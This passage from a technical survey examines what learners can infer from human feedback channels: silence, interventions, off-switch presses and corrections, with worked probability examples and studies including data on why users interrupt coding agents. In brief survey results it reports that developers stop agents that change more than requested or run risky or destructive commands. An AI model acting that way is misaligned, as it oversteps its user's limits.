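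Some researchers have given real people several feedback channels. In *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning* (2024), one group of participants taught a robot through ratings and several other kinds of input. The study examined which kinds they used and how usable they found them, and compared their use with the robot's progress. Its hypothesis about this choice was that people would favour some kinds of input over others. Under the meta-choice hypothesis, by contrast, the same person should change channels when her preferences or the robot's mistake change.

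Milli's 2022 dissertation has a chapter on meta-choice, but it reports the same simulations as the 2020 paper. Searches for later work have found no other system that models the choice of channel as evidence about the reward, and none that does so with real people. One could exist under another name, but as of December 2026 the published evidence for meta-choice appears to be the two simulated experiments.

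The same dissertation includes an experiment with human data on a closely related inference. Suppose a person can reach a goal by walking over grass or along a pavement, and a robot watching her doesn't know whether walking on grass is allowed. If it is, a person who only wants to reach the goal is equally likely to take either route, but a person who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects to be taught will therefore treat a walk along the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden. Like a learner that uses meta-choice, it draws a conclusion from an option the person passed up.

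Milli and Dragan proved that a learner always does worse if it expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching than if it fails to expect teaching from someone who is. In their experiment, people were trying to teach, but a learner that assumed they were simply pursuing the reward still inferred the reward better than one that expected teaching. The model of teaching came from cognitive science, and Milli and Dragan had fitted it to the human data, which it predicted fairly well.

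This does not count directly against meta-choice, which also assumes that people pursue the reward. But it means that a future test with real people would have to measure both the model's predictions and the learner's inferences, because a model could predict quite accurately which channel people will use and still make the learner worse at inferring what they want.

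## What can be inferred when a person does nothing?

Supervisors often do nothing, even when they are free to step in. In *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), ten people could take over a robot arm whenever they liked, but they did so only about 30% to 40% of the time. Otherwise they were silent, meaning they gave no feedback although a channel was open. A learner that ignores silence therefore discards most of its record of the person.

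To use that record, the learner needs some idea of why people stay silent. Researchers have worked with two answers. One is that silence means the machine is doing well enough. The other is that the meaning of silence depends on the teacher's habits, because some teachers respond mainly to success and others mainly to mistakes. Both answers assume that the person is watching.

### Silence as "good enough"

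Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues turned the first answer into an explicit model of the supervisor in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). In their model, she considers some combinations of situation and action good enough. She leaves the robot in control while it keeps to those, even if she would have acted differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it strays.

They built a method called Expert Intervention Learning on this model and tried it on a robot car a tenth the size of a real one. At each step the car chooses among 64 short manoeuvres. The learner assigns every manoeuvre a cost Q(s, a), where s is the car's situation and a the manoeuvre, and the car takes the cheapest. The supervisor's behaviour puts constraints on these costs:

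- While she is silent, the car's manoeuvres must satisfy Q(s, a) ≤ B, where B is a fixed threshold.
- For the last 15 steps before she takes over, about 3 metres of driving, they must satisfy Q(s, a) > B.
- While she is driving, the manoeuvre she chooses must cost less than every alternative.

Training adjusts the costs to violate the constraints as little as possible. The learner can infer from silence only that a manoeuvre was on the acceptable side of the threshold, not that it was better than any other acceptable one.

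Comparing Expert Intervention Learning with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only from the stretches when the human is driving, shows what silence adds. Spencer and colleagues trained a real car with each method to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger needed fewer steps of human driving before the car reliably avoided collisions (223, compared with 311), but its car weaved. On a measure of how abruptly the steering changes, it scored 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for a human driver. Rescues tend to be abrupt, so a car that learns only from them learns to steer abruptly. The silent stretches provided examples of smoother driving that the supervisor had accepted.

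In this experiment, the supervisor's silence was evidence of a preference for smooth driving, partly because she had been instructed to intervene as consistently as possible in response to collisions and jerky steering.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, tested less suitable supervisors in simulation. When the simulated expert tolerated almost anything, the car received neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn. In a separate racing game, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. The learner mistook some bad situations for good ones and some good ones for bad, and its performance levelled off early. The method needs a supervisor whose standard is strict enough and stable, and a learner can't tell from a lack of intervention alone whether it has such a supervisor.

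### What she expects and what stepping in costs

A fixed threshold leaves out the reasons a supervisor might have for tolerating a mistake. Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate two of them with a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to step in because she expects the robot to knock the jar over. She would be less likely to step in if the jar were plastic, because knocking it over would be less serious.

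In their model, she intervenes only if her own action would be sufficiently better than what she expects the robot to do:

P(she intervenes | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, so higher is now better. The action a is what she would do herself, and E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions she expects from the robot. The constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. Models of this form are called probit models. She might take any of several actions, so the full formula averages over them using Boltzmann probabilities.

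The effort cost has a large effect on what silence means. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether she treasures the jar or would hardly miss it. Her own action beats what she expects of the robot by 3 points if she treasures it and by 1 point if she doesn't. She stays silent, and the likelihood ratio depends on c as follows:

| Effort c | Probability of silence if she treasures the jar | Probability of silence if she would hardly miss it | Ratio in favour of "hardly miss it" |
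|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 118 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 1.2 |

If intervening takes no effort, a person's silence is strong evidence that they care little about the outcome. If it takes a lot of effort, most people would stay silent whether or not they cared, so their silence is almost no evidence of what they want. A learner that underestimates the effort will mistake reluctance to intervene for approval.

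Her expectations matter as much. A supervisor usually has to decide whether to intervene before she sees the robot's next action, so she relies on a mental model of the robot. Suppose she thinks it has an even chance of steering clear of the jar, and steering clear would be as good as anything she could achieve by intervening. The two gaps shrink to 1.5 and 0.5 points. With c = 2, the probability of silence becomes 0.69 if she treasures the jar and 0.93 if she doesn't, and the ratio drops from 5.3 to 1.35. If she is certain that the robot will steer clear, both gaps are zero and her silence provides no evidence about whether she treasures the jar, even if the robot is about to smash it.

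MILE, the method that Korkmaz and Bıyık built on this formula, has to estimate both her mental model and what she would do herself. In the Boltzmann formula, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so they simplify the task by replacing the unknown values with the probabilities of her actions. They train one neural network to represent how she would act and another to represent what she expects of the robot. Training adjusts both networks to predict when she steps in and when she stays silent, and also adjusts the first to predict what she does after taking over. The first network then controls the robot, and the second is no longer needed.

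Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and opening a drawer. After 15 episodes, MILE did at least as well as every competing method on every task. When they trained it one episode at a time on two of the tasks, it matched the expert supervising it within 10 episodes and later outperformed that expert. As in the simulations of meta-choice, the simulated supervisor followed the formula that the learner assumed, which gave MILE an advantage.

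The tests with real people avoid that problem. In one, a person supervised a robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The arm could not do this at first, but after four rounds of training with three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the competing methods made little progress. In the study with ten participants, MILE's model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained only to classify them, and better than a rule that always predicted that the person would do nothing. This is evidence that when people step in depends partly on how the action they would take compares with the one they expect from the robot.

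MILE provides weaker evidence about effort. Its parameter c is set separately for each task. In the simulations it ranged from 3 to 150, and Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned it to keep interventions below 30%. Nobody measured how effortful participants found intervening. A value of c that produces the right number of interventions could represent effort, patience or the scale of the rewards, and these have different implications for what the person wants.

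Korkmaz and Bıyık also name two limitations that affect what their model can infer from silence. The model accounts only for the current moment, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers by itself. It also assumes that the person's mental model is accurate. Showing participants three of the robot's attempts before the study helped make that assumption reasonable, but an ordinary user may have no such introduction.

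One remedy is to show the supervisor what the machine is about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) displayed a simulated car's predicted path on the screen, one second ahead. A supervisor who leaves the car alone has then at least had the chance to see where it was going, so her decision not to intervene depends less on guesswork. In their test with a human supervisor, a car trained this way completed 76% of unfamiliar drives after 10,000 steps. A car trained with Expert Intervention Learning completed 1%, although the human had controlled it for 69% of the training steps, compared with 29% for the first car.

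That comparison changes too many things at once to show what went wrong with the interpretation of silence. Cai and colleagues also use each intervention differently, assuming that the person would prefer her correction at several predicted future positions as well as the current one. Their training data comes only from interventions. The better method in this test gave the supervisor more reason to trust her decision not to intervene, but did not learn from that decision directly.

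### Interventions as penalties

Reinforcement learning is a simpler way to use the timing of interventions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, so the robot learns to act in ways that don't lead people to intervene. When the person does nothing, a flawless action and a barely tolerable one both receive 0, the highest reward available.

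The method doesn't require the supervisor to be skilled, only to recognise mistakes, which is often easier than correcting them well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying her would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, whereas penalising the steps that made her intervene teaches it to stay out of such situations.

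To find out how much information the timing carries, Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated supervisor. One intervened at random. The other intervened with probability 0.95 when she judged her own action to be better than the robot's by a set margin, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Her judgement could be better than her driving, as it often is for people. They scored the results so that a reference expert would get 100:

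| Task | Judgement-based interventions | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 |
| Hopping on one leg | 109 | 91 |

These are averages over supervisors of different skill. With a walking supervisor only about 20% as good as the reference expert, the scores were 103 and 19. The timing clearly carried useful information, but it can't have been the only source of success in hopping, where random interventions also scored high. The robot did worse when the supervisor's judgement was worse. Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm, which learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate in about 20 minutes and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

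These successes depend on the person objecting to enough of the wrong behaviours. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give the example of a supervisor who stops a simulated spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid interventions by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. When they trained it only to avoid interventions, it learned to stay in the air.

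They measure how informative a supervisor is by taking all the behaviours that minimise interventions and finding the largest difference in true reward between any two. If she intervenes at every departure from the best behaviour, only that behaviour remains and the difference is zero. If she objects to just one bad action in one situation, many behaviours remain, and some may be useless. Supervisors who care about progress rule out more of these. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026), for instance, tended to step in when a robot's progress stalled, so they might well have objected to a spacecraft that hovered.

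Pronovost and colleagues get around the problem by starting with a robot that already has some useful training and penalising it for departing from its earlier behaviour. The spacecraft then landed. The earlier training supplied the information about the goal that was missing from the supervisor's silence. Like the hovering spacecraft, a learner that tried to infer her reward function from silence alone could infer one thing she objects to, but very little about what she wants done.

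### Silence as a teacher's habit

All these methods assume that people act when they are dissatisfied and say nothing when they are satisfied. This is natural if people can only intervene. If they can also praise the machine, many do so when satisfied and say nothing when dissatisfied.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, asked people online to train an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points around the field, and the dog moved up, down, left or right. The trainers could reward or punish each move with a key press, or do nothing. Loftin and colleagues sorted them by whether they responded to more than half of the right moves and more than half of the wrong ones:

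| Strategy | Usual response to a right move | Usual response to a wrong move | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

(These counts add up to 227, although the two studies had only 169 participants. Many people trained more than one dog, so the table probably counts some of them more than once.)

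A supervisor who intervenes only when something goes wrong resembles the punishment-focused trainers, who are 3% of the total. More than half the trainers used silence mainly for mistakes, so a learner that assumed silence meant "good enough" would have systematically misinterpreted their silence.

Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), describes a trainer's habits with two numbers. When she thinks a move is right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. When she thinks it is wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. She also misjudges a move with probability ε. The probabilities of silence are therefore

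P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻,

P(silence | wrong) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

Suppose a reward-focused trainer misjudges 10% of moves, and is silent after 10% of the moves she thinks are right and 90% of those she thinks are wrong. The probability of silence is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a right move and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 after a wrong one, so her silence favours "wrong" by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. For a punishment-focused trainer, the two silence rates are swapped, and silence favours "right" by 4.6 to 1. If the rates are equal, as they roughly are for balanced and inactive trainers, silence provides no evidence.

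A key press is much safer to interpret than silence. With the same error rate, a reward is nine times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one (0.9/0.1). This ratio holds whatever the trainer's strategy, because her silence rates cancel out of it.

If a learner knows nothing about its trainer, it can average over the strategies. Suppose the four types occur in the proportions that Loftin and colleagues found, and "usually silent" and "usually responds" always mean silence rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability of silence is then 0.17 after a right move and 0.51 after a wrong one. Silence from these trainers therefore favours "wrong" by about 2.9 to 1, so the learner's best first guess is that the move was wrong, rather than good enough.

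The difference between the dog and the robot car lies partly in the available channels. The car's supervisor had no way to praise it, so a satisfied supervisor could only stay silent. The dog's trainers could use the reward key, which left silence free to mean something else. This supports the basic idea of meta-choice, that what a person does depends on what else she could have done. But the trainers all had the same two keys and the same task, and still used them differently. A complete list of channels would therefore not have been enough to interpret their silence. (Habit can make an active response equally hard to interpret, as when a user approves every permission prompt without reading it.)

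### Learning a teacher's habits

SABL needs to be given the silence rates, but Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them while it learns the task. Once some rewards and punishments have made clear which move is right for one of the twelve points, I-SABL can check whether silence tends to follow right or wrong moves there. It can then use that pattern to interpret silence at the other points.

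The learner can infer a trainer's strategy from only a few silences. Suppose the learner considers the first three strategies in the table equally likely, with the same rates as before, and the trainer is silent after a move that the learner already knows to be wrong. The probability of that silence is 0.82 if she is reward-focused, 0.18 if she is punishment-focused and 0.10 if she is balanced. The probability that she is reward-focused therefore rises from one third to 75%, and a second such silence increases it to 94%. For this calculation, the learner must know the right answer from another source, which here is the explicit feedback.

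Loftin and colleagues ran two studies, the first with university students and amateur dog trainers and the second with only dog trainers. The first study compared SABL with two learners that treat feedback as a numerical reward. One ignored silence and the other counted it as a reward of zero. SABL learned the right move for all twelve points in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the others. This advantage may not have come from interpreting silence, because SABL also handles rewards and punishments differently. It treats them as evidence about which move is right, whereas the other learners add them up as scores.

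The second study is a better test because it compared SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned every move in 50% of sessions, against 23% for SABL, and needed fewer steps to do so. The two did not differ significantly in how fast they learned the first half or three quarters of the moves. That fits the explanation that I-SABL has to learn something about the trainer before it can use her silence. The study was small: it had 43 participants, and only 26 of them finished training at least one dog.

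Simulated trainers made it possible to test what happens when the learner has the wrong strategy in mind. They taught an agent to reach a goal in a grid while avoiding certain obstacles, and there were 192 possible policies to distinguish. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right one:

| Learner | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
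| SABL with the correct strategy | 65 | 51 |
| I-SABL | 69 | 76 |
| SABL assuming a balanced trainer | 153 | 191 |
| SABL assuming the opposite strategy | Usually failed | Usually failed |

A learner that assumes a balanced trainer ignores silence, and it learned two to four times slower than one that knew the trainer's strategy. A learner that assumed the opposite of the trainer's actual strategy failed to find the right policy in most runs, because it counted silence after mistakes as approval or silence after successes as criticism. Ignoring silence discards evidence, but the learner can still find the right policy from explicit feedback. If it misinterprets silence, the explicit feedback has to outweigh false evidence that keeps accumulating.

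I-SABL avoids most of this risk because it learns the trainer's habit instead of assuming it. It still assumes that the habit is stable and that the trainer notices every move. If a trainer rewards the dog eagerly at first and then loses interest, a learner that has classed her as reward-focused will infer that she is increasingly dissatisfied.

### Was she watching?

The lava example from the earlier sections shows how much an inference from inaction depends on the person's attention. She cares mostly about the lava under hypothesis A and mostly about the goal under hypothesis B. This time the robot crosses all three lava tiles, and she neither switches it off nor corrects it.

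In Jeon and colleagues' model, doing nothing is an option within the off-switch channel. To be silent, she has to choose the switch and then leave it unpressed. With every β and β₀ equal to 1, the figures from the earlier calculation give:

| | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses the switch | 0.769 | 0.269 |
| She then leaves it unpressed | 0.0067 | 0.269 |
| Both, so she is silent | 0.0051 | 0.0723 |

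The likelihood ratio is 0.0723/0.0051, or about 14 in favour of B. A learner that began at even odds would give B a probability of 0.93. The model awkwardly treats silence as a failure to press a switch that she had already decided to use, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If doing nothing is also an option in the correction channel, the ratio is about 16.5.

In the table, silence is improbable under both hypotheses, because even a person who cares mostly about the goal would rather correct the robot than let it cross three tiles. When neither hypothesis explains an observation well, the learner should be cautious and consider whether something else caused it, such as the person looking at her phone.

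Let w be the probability that she was watching. If she wasn't, she is silent whatever her preferences are. If p is the probability of silence when she is watching, then overall

P(silence) = (1 − w) + w · p.

With w = 0.9, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0051 = 0.105 under A and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0723 = 0.165 under B. The ratio drops from 14 to about 1.6:

| Probability that she was watching | Ratio in favour of B | Probability of B after her silence |
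|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 5.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.52 |

A 1% chance that she was looking away cuts the ratio by more than half, and a 10% chance removes nearly all of the evidence. The probabilities of silence under A and B are small, so the much larger probability that she missed what happened outweighs them. Her silence is better evidence about her attention than about her preferences. If the learner assigned a 90% probability to her watching beforehand, her silence should lower it to 26%.

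Inattention weakens the evidence less when silence is what we would expect from a satisfied person. Suppose that a person watching the robot stays silent with probability 0.95 if she approves of its behaviour and 0.05 if she objects. Her silence then favours approval by 19 to 1 if she was certainly watching, and still by 6.6 to 1 if the probability w that she was watching is 0.9. If w is the same whether she approves or objects, the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − w), because the probability of silence is between 1 − w and 1 in both cases. This limit is 10 to 1 at w = 0.9 and 2 to 1 at w = 0.5.

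A deliberate press of the switch has no such limit. She can press it only if she is paying attention, so w multiplies the probability of a press under both hypotheses and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The ratio is still 3.89, as in the earlier calculation, whether she watches all the time or half of it. Uncertainty about attention therefore limits what the learner can infer from silence but not from a press, even though its formula treats both as choices from a set.

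Whether she watches the robot may also depend on what she wants. Someone who worries about the lava has more reason to watch. If she would be watching with probability 0.95 under A and 0.8 under B, her silence favours B by 4.7 to 1. The probabilities could also be reversed, perhaps because a person who minds the lava has bought a robot that she trusts to avoid it. Her silence would then favour A by 1.7 to 1. Whether silence favours A or B can therefore depend on why people look away.

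Repeated silence makes the problem worse if the learner treats each silence as separate evidence. Suppose the robot crosses the lava on ten runs and she never reacts. If her attention varied independently from run to run, with w = 0.9 each time, the ratios would multiply to about 96 to 1 in favour of B. But a person who isn't watching one run is often not watching the next. If there was instead a 10% chance that she had left before the first run and would not come back, the ratio for all ten silences would be almost exactly 1. Someone who was present would hardly ever stay silent ten times under either hypothesis, so the learner should conclude that she had left and that it has learned almost nothing about the lava.

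## What does stopping a system reveal that correcting it does not?

Pressing the off switch shows that the person was paying attention, which silence doesn't. But it doesn't show what she wanted instead, whereas a correction shows at least part of that. A learner that uses meta-choice tries to infer more from a stop by considering that she could have corrected the machine and didn't.

### What each act compares

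A stop compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so the learner finds out only about what lay ahead on that path. Larian and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a stop can constrain the weights only through features that occur on the path the robot was following. If the robot was heading for lava and its route never touched the rug, stopping it on that route, however many times, won't reveal how the person feels about the rug. A correction compares two different routes, so it can provide evidence about the rug if either route crosses it.

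In one example grid, unlimited stops ruled out fewer reward functions than unlimited feedback of any other kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that stops can only supplement other feedback, since they are infrequent and don't suggest an alternative action.

Stops do better than comparisons when one danger matters more than everything else. In a second set of grids, Larian and colleagues made entering lava by far the worst thing a robot could do. When they selected feedback at random, stops led to lower regret than comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, whereas the two randomly chosen trajectories in a comparison seldom differed in how much lava they touched.

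The timing of a stop can also add information. Ghosal and colleagues treat a stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have pressed the switch. In the earlier lava example, the person cares mostly about the lava under hypothesis A and mostly about the goal under hypothesis B. This time, she stops the robot after it has crossed one of the three tiles.

| When the robot stops | Reward under A | Reward under B |
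|---|---|---|
| Before the lava | 0 | 0 |
| After one tile | −2 | −1 |
| After two tiles | −4 | −2 |
| Never: three tiles, then the goal | −5 | −1 |

If her only options were to stop the robot there or let it continue, a stop has probability 0.95 under A and 0.50 under B, so it favours A by 1.9 to 1. If she could have stopped it at any of the points in the table, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.20, and the same stop favours B by 1.7 to 1, because under A she minds lava enough that she would probably have stopped the robot earlier.

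Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the robot's planned trajectory. Someone who realised where the robot was going only when it reached the first tile, or who needed a second to find the button, could not have stopped it earlier. A learner that assumes they could have can wrongly infer that the person tolerates lava, when they were only slow to react.

### The argument from the missing correction

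Meta-choice adds a comparison with a different control. Put as an argument, it goes like this:

1. She stopped the machine, so she preferred halting to what it was about to do.
2. She could have corrected it instead, and she knew that.
3. If a correction would have got her something better than halting, she would have made one.
4. Therefore no correction available to her was better than halting.

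A literal learner takes only the first step of the argument. If the person never errs, the full argument would rule out hypothesis B, because under B they would have chosen the better correction, worth 1, over halting, worth 0.

The preference for halting is the safest of these steps, but it doesn't show that she disliked the machine's behaviour. If the machine has already done everything she needed, its remaining actions are pointless, and she would prefer halting only because it saves time. She may also have stopped it to finish the job herself.

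Assuming that she had a correction in mind is riskier. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrated routes to a robot and considered only those that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The learner's model of her options included one more route, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. When she chose a long route through some lava, the learner treated this as evidence that she had rejected the safe one, and the resulting policy lost 0.67 points compared with one based on her real options. Someone who sees a robot heading for lava may likewise think only of switching it off.

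Even if a person thinks of a correction, she may have good reasons not to make it. It may take so long that a robot heading for lava would get there first, or she may lack the skill to carry it out. In other cases, she may see that the behaviour is wrong without knowing what would be right, as when an unfamiliar program starts deleting files.

Jeon and colleagues' model can account for a lack of skill or knowledge, because it values a channel by averaging over what she would do with it. We should therefore conclude only that halting was better than a correction *as she was likely to carry it out*. This hardly matters in the original lava example, where a botched correction adds only one extra tile. Suppose instead that a botched correction sends the robot over five tiles. If she usually picks the better correction (β = 1), her choice of the switch favours A by 3.1 to 1. If she is as likely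 to botch the correction as to get it right, the factor is only 1.5, because the switch is then the sensible choice even if she mostly wants the robot to arrive. A learner that overestimates her skill will mistake her caution for a strong dislike of lava.

### Adding the effort of a correction

As an earlier example showed, a stop is weaker evidence when correcting takes effort, which the basic model leaves out. The simplest way to include effort is to subtract a cost kᵢ from the value of each channel:

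P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · (Vᵢ(r) − kᵢ)) ÷ Σ exp(β₀ · (Vⱼ(r) − kⱼ)).

Suppose that correcting the robot costs 1.5 points of effort, using the switch costs nothing, and β₀ = 1. The other figures are those of the original lava example:

| | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the switch | −0.033 | −0.269 |
| Value of corrections, ignoring effort | −1.238 | 0.731 |
| Value of corrections, minus 1.5 for effort | −2.738 | −0.769 |

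With two channels, only the difference in value counts. The probability that she chooses the switch is now:

- Under A: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2.705)) = 0.937, up from 0.769.
- Under B: 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.500)) = 0.622, up from 0.269.

The factor from the choice of channel falls from 0.769/0.269, or 2.86, to 0.937/0.622, or about 1.5. The press itself still contributes a factor of 1.36, so the overall likelihood ratio falls from 3.89 to 2.05. Starting from even odds, the learner should give A a probability of 0.67, while a learner that doesn't account for the effort would give it 0.80.

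The error can accumulate over repeated runs, as it does with a habitual user of the switch. A person with preferences B who faces this effort chooses the switch 62% of the time, while the unaware learner expects a rate of 27% from someone with preferences B and 77% from someone with preferences A.

Effort, by contrast, makes a correction stronger evidence, because someone who goes to the trouble of pushing the arm presumably expects to gain something by it. After the better correction, the probability of B is 0.83 if the calculation includes effort and 0.72 if it does not. A learner that ignores effort therefore treats stops as stronger evidence than they are and corrections as weaker evidence than they are.

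The number 1.5 is invented, and it would be hard to replace with a measured one because the cost has to be on the same scale as the reward that the learner is trying to infer, and it may differ from person to person. Ghosal and colleagues left the cost of feedback in time and mental effort to future work. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) suggests that a large red button is more natural for people to use than feedback on individual actions, and perhaps less noisy. If so, the switch has advantages that are unrelated to the lava.

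There is some evidence that people weigh the effort of correcting a system. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on a user's behalf. 38% said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. This concerns whether to use an agent at all, but deciding to stop one and take over involves the same trade-off.

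### Why people interrupt a coding agent

Coding agents also provide evidence about the reasons for real stops. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company used its AI model, Claude, to classify 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code. The last two columns of the table compare the reasons with the argument for meta-choice:

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Did continuing have low reward? | Was a correction worth making? |
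|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Usually | Yes |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes | Unclear |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Only in that little was left to gain | No, nothing was wrong |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | Not necessarily | No, nothing was wrong |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Yes, under the new requirements | Yes |

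The literal reading, that the planned behaviour had low reward, fits the interruptions in which people supplied corrections or changed the requirements, which make up 37% of the total. The "slow, hanging or excessive" group is mixed, because an agent that does far more than the user asked is behaving badly, but one that is merely slow may be doing the right thing. Counting the whole group would raise the share to 54%. The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 86%, depending on how many of the mixed and unlisted cases fit.

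The further inference, that no correction was worth making, is much less accurate. It is wrong for the same 37%, because those users interrupted to correct or redirect the agent. It is right for the 14% who had enough help or wanted to take the next step, but only because there was nothing to correct. Of the listed reasons, only "slow, hanging or excessive" could cover many users who thought the agent's behaviour was bad and not worth correcting.

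This result depends partly on how the tool works. The switch in the lava grid ends the run, but a Claude Code user can interrupt it to give feedback and then let it continue, so stopping is often part of a correction rather than an alternative to one. The classification is also uncertain, because Claude inferred users' reasons from the surrounding session without anyone asking them, and Anthropic merged some related groups by hand.

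Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene. 65% said the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 54% that its approach is wrong or overcomplicated, and 51% that it has changed more than they requested. Fewer mentioned an agent that was about to modify files it should leave alone (35%) or run a risky or destructive command (34%). These percentages count developers, who could give several reasons, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's shares of interruptions. They still support the literal reading, since all five reasons are objections to what the agent was doing or about to do. But only the last two resemble the lava example, where halting may be better than any correction, because the obvious remedy for a misunderstood task is to explain it.

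Stops for unrelated reasons also limit how strong the evidence can be. In the previous section, a deliberate press had no such limit, because the person could press only if she was watching. That result assumed that every press was a response to the robot's behaviour. Let u be the probability that she stops the robot on a given run for some unrelated reason, such as wanting to do the job herself. If p is the probability of a press otherwise, then

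P(press) = u + (1 − u) · p.

In the lava example without effort, p is 0.764 under A and 0.197 under B. Setting u to 0.1 raises the probabilities to 0.788 and 0.277 and lowers the likelihood ratio from 3.9 to 2.8. If u is the same under both hypotheses, the ratio cannot exceed 1/u, which is 10 here, however reliably she chooses her channel.

Real users can also wait and correct the agent afterwards, an option the lava example leaves out. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but they objected to its finished work after 45.7% of turns. A user who interrupts has therefore chosen not to correct the agent in the more usual way. Her stop may reveal that waiting would have made things worse, perhaps because the agent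 was wasting time or about to do damage. The work may still have been correctable.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave its planning mode and start carrying out the plan, although this step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in at this point to redirect the agent before it changes any code. These users stop the agent then because correcting it still takes little work.

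### When an instruction follows the stop

A person's next message can settle what a stop meant. Baumann and colleagues describe a session in which a user asked an agent to update a README file, the document that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and sent the original request again, word for word. The stop alone could have meant that the user had lost interest in the update. The repeated request shows that the user still wanted it and objected only to how the agent was pursuing it.

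The same stop would have meant something different with a different message. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents that navigate websites by having a program interrupt them partway through a task with a message that updates the request. The agent's earlier actions may have been right for the original request. A learner that assumes one fixed reward function would wrongly count the stop as evidence against those actions, when it should conclude that the user now wants something else.

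Interruptions of voice assistants vary just as much. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how such assistants recover when a caller cuts in, distinguishes six types of interruption. A caller may add a detail, which the assistant should deal with before resuming. An impatient caller may want it to skip the explanation. Others raise an unrelated matter or refuse to give some information. All of them talk over the assistant, so it has to use what they say to work out which response is appropriate.

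The lava example shows how much a later instruction can change the inference. Suppose the person can press the switch and then either leave the robot off or tell it to take the route over one lava tile. With every β equal to 1 and effort ignored, she gives this instruction with probability 0.27 under A and 0.73 under B. Pressing the switch is now more attractive under B, because she can stop the robot first and still get it to the goal.

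One learner takes this possibility into account from the start. The other treats the stop as final, and then treats whatever she does next as a separate piece of evidence:

| What the learner has observed | Probability of A if it allows for a later instruction | Probability of A if it treats the stop as final |
|---|---|---|
| She stops the robot | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| She then sends it over one tile | 0.41 | 0.59 |
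| She leaves it off instead | 0.84 | 0.91 |

If she sends the robot on, the two learners end up favouring different hypotheses. The one that treated the stop as final still favours the hypothesis that she cares mostly about the lava, because it took the stop as a rejection of every correction. But she may have stopped the robot to give herself time to make a correction. A learner can avoid much of this error by waiting for her next message before drawing strong conclusions.

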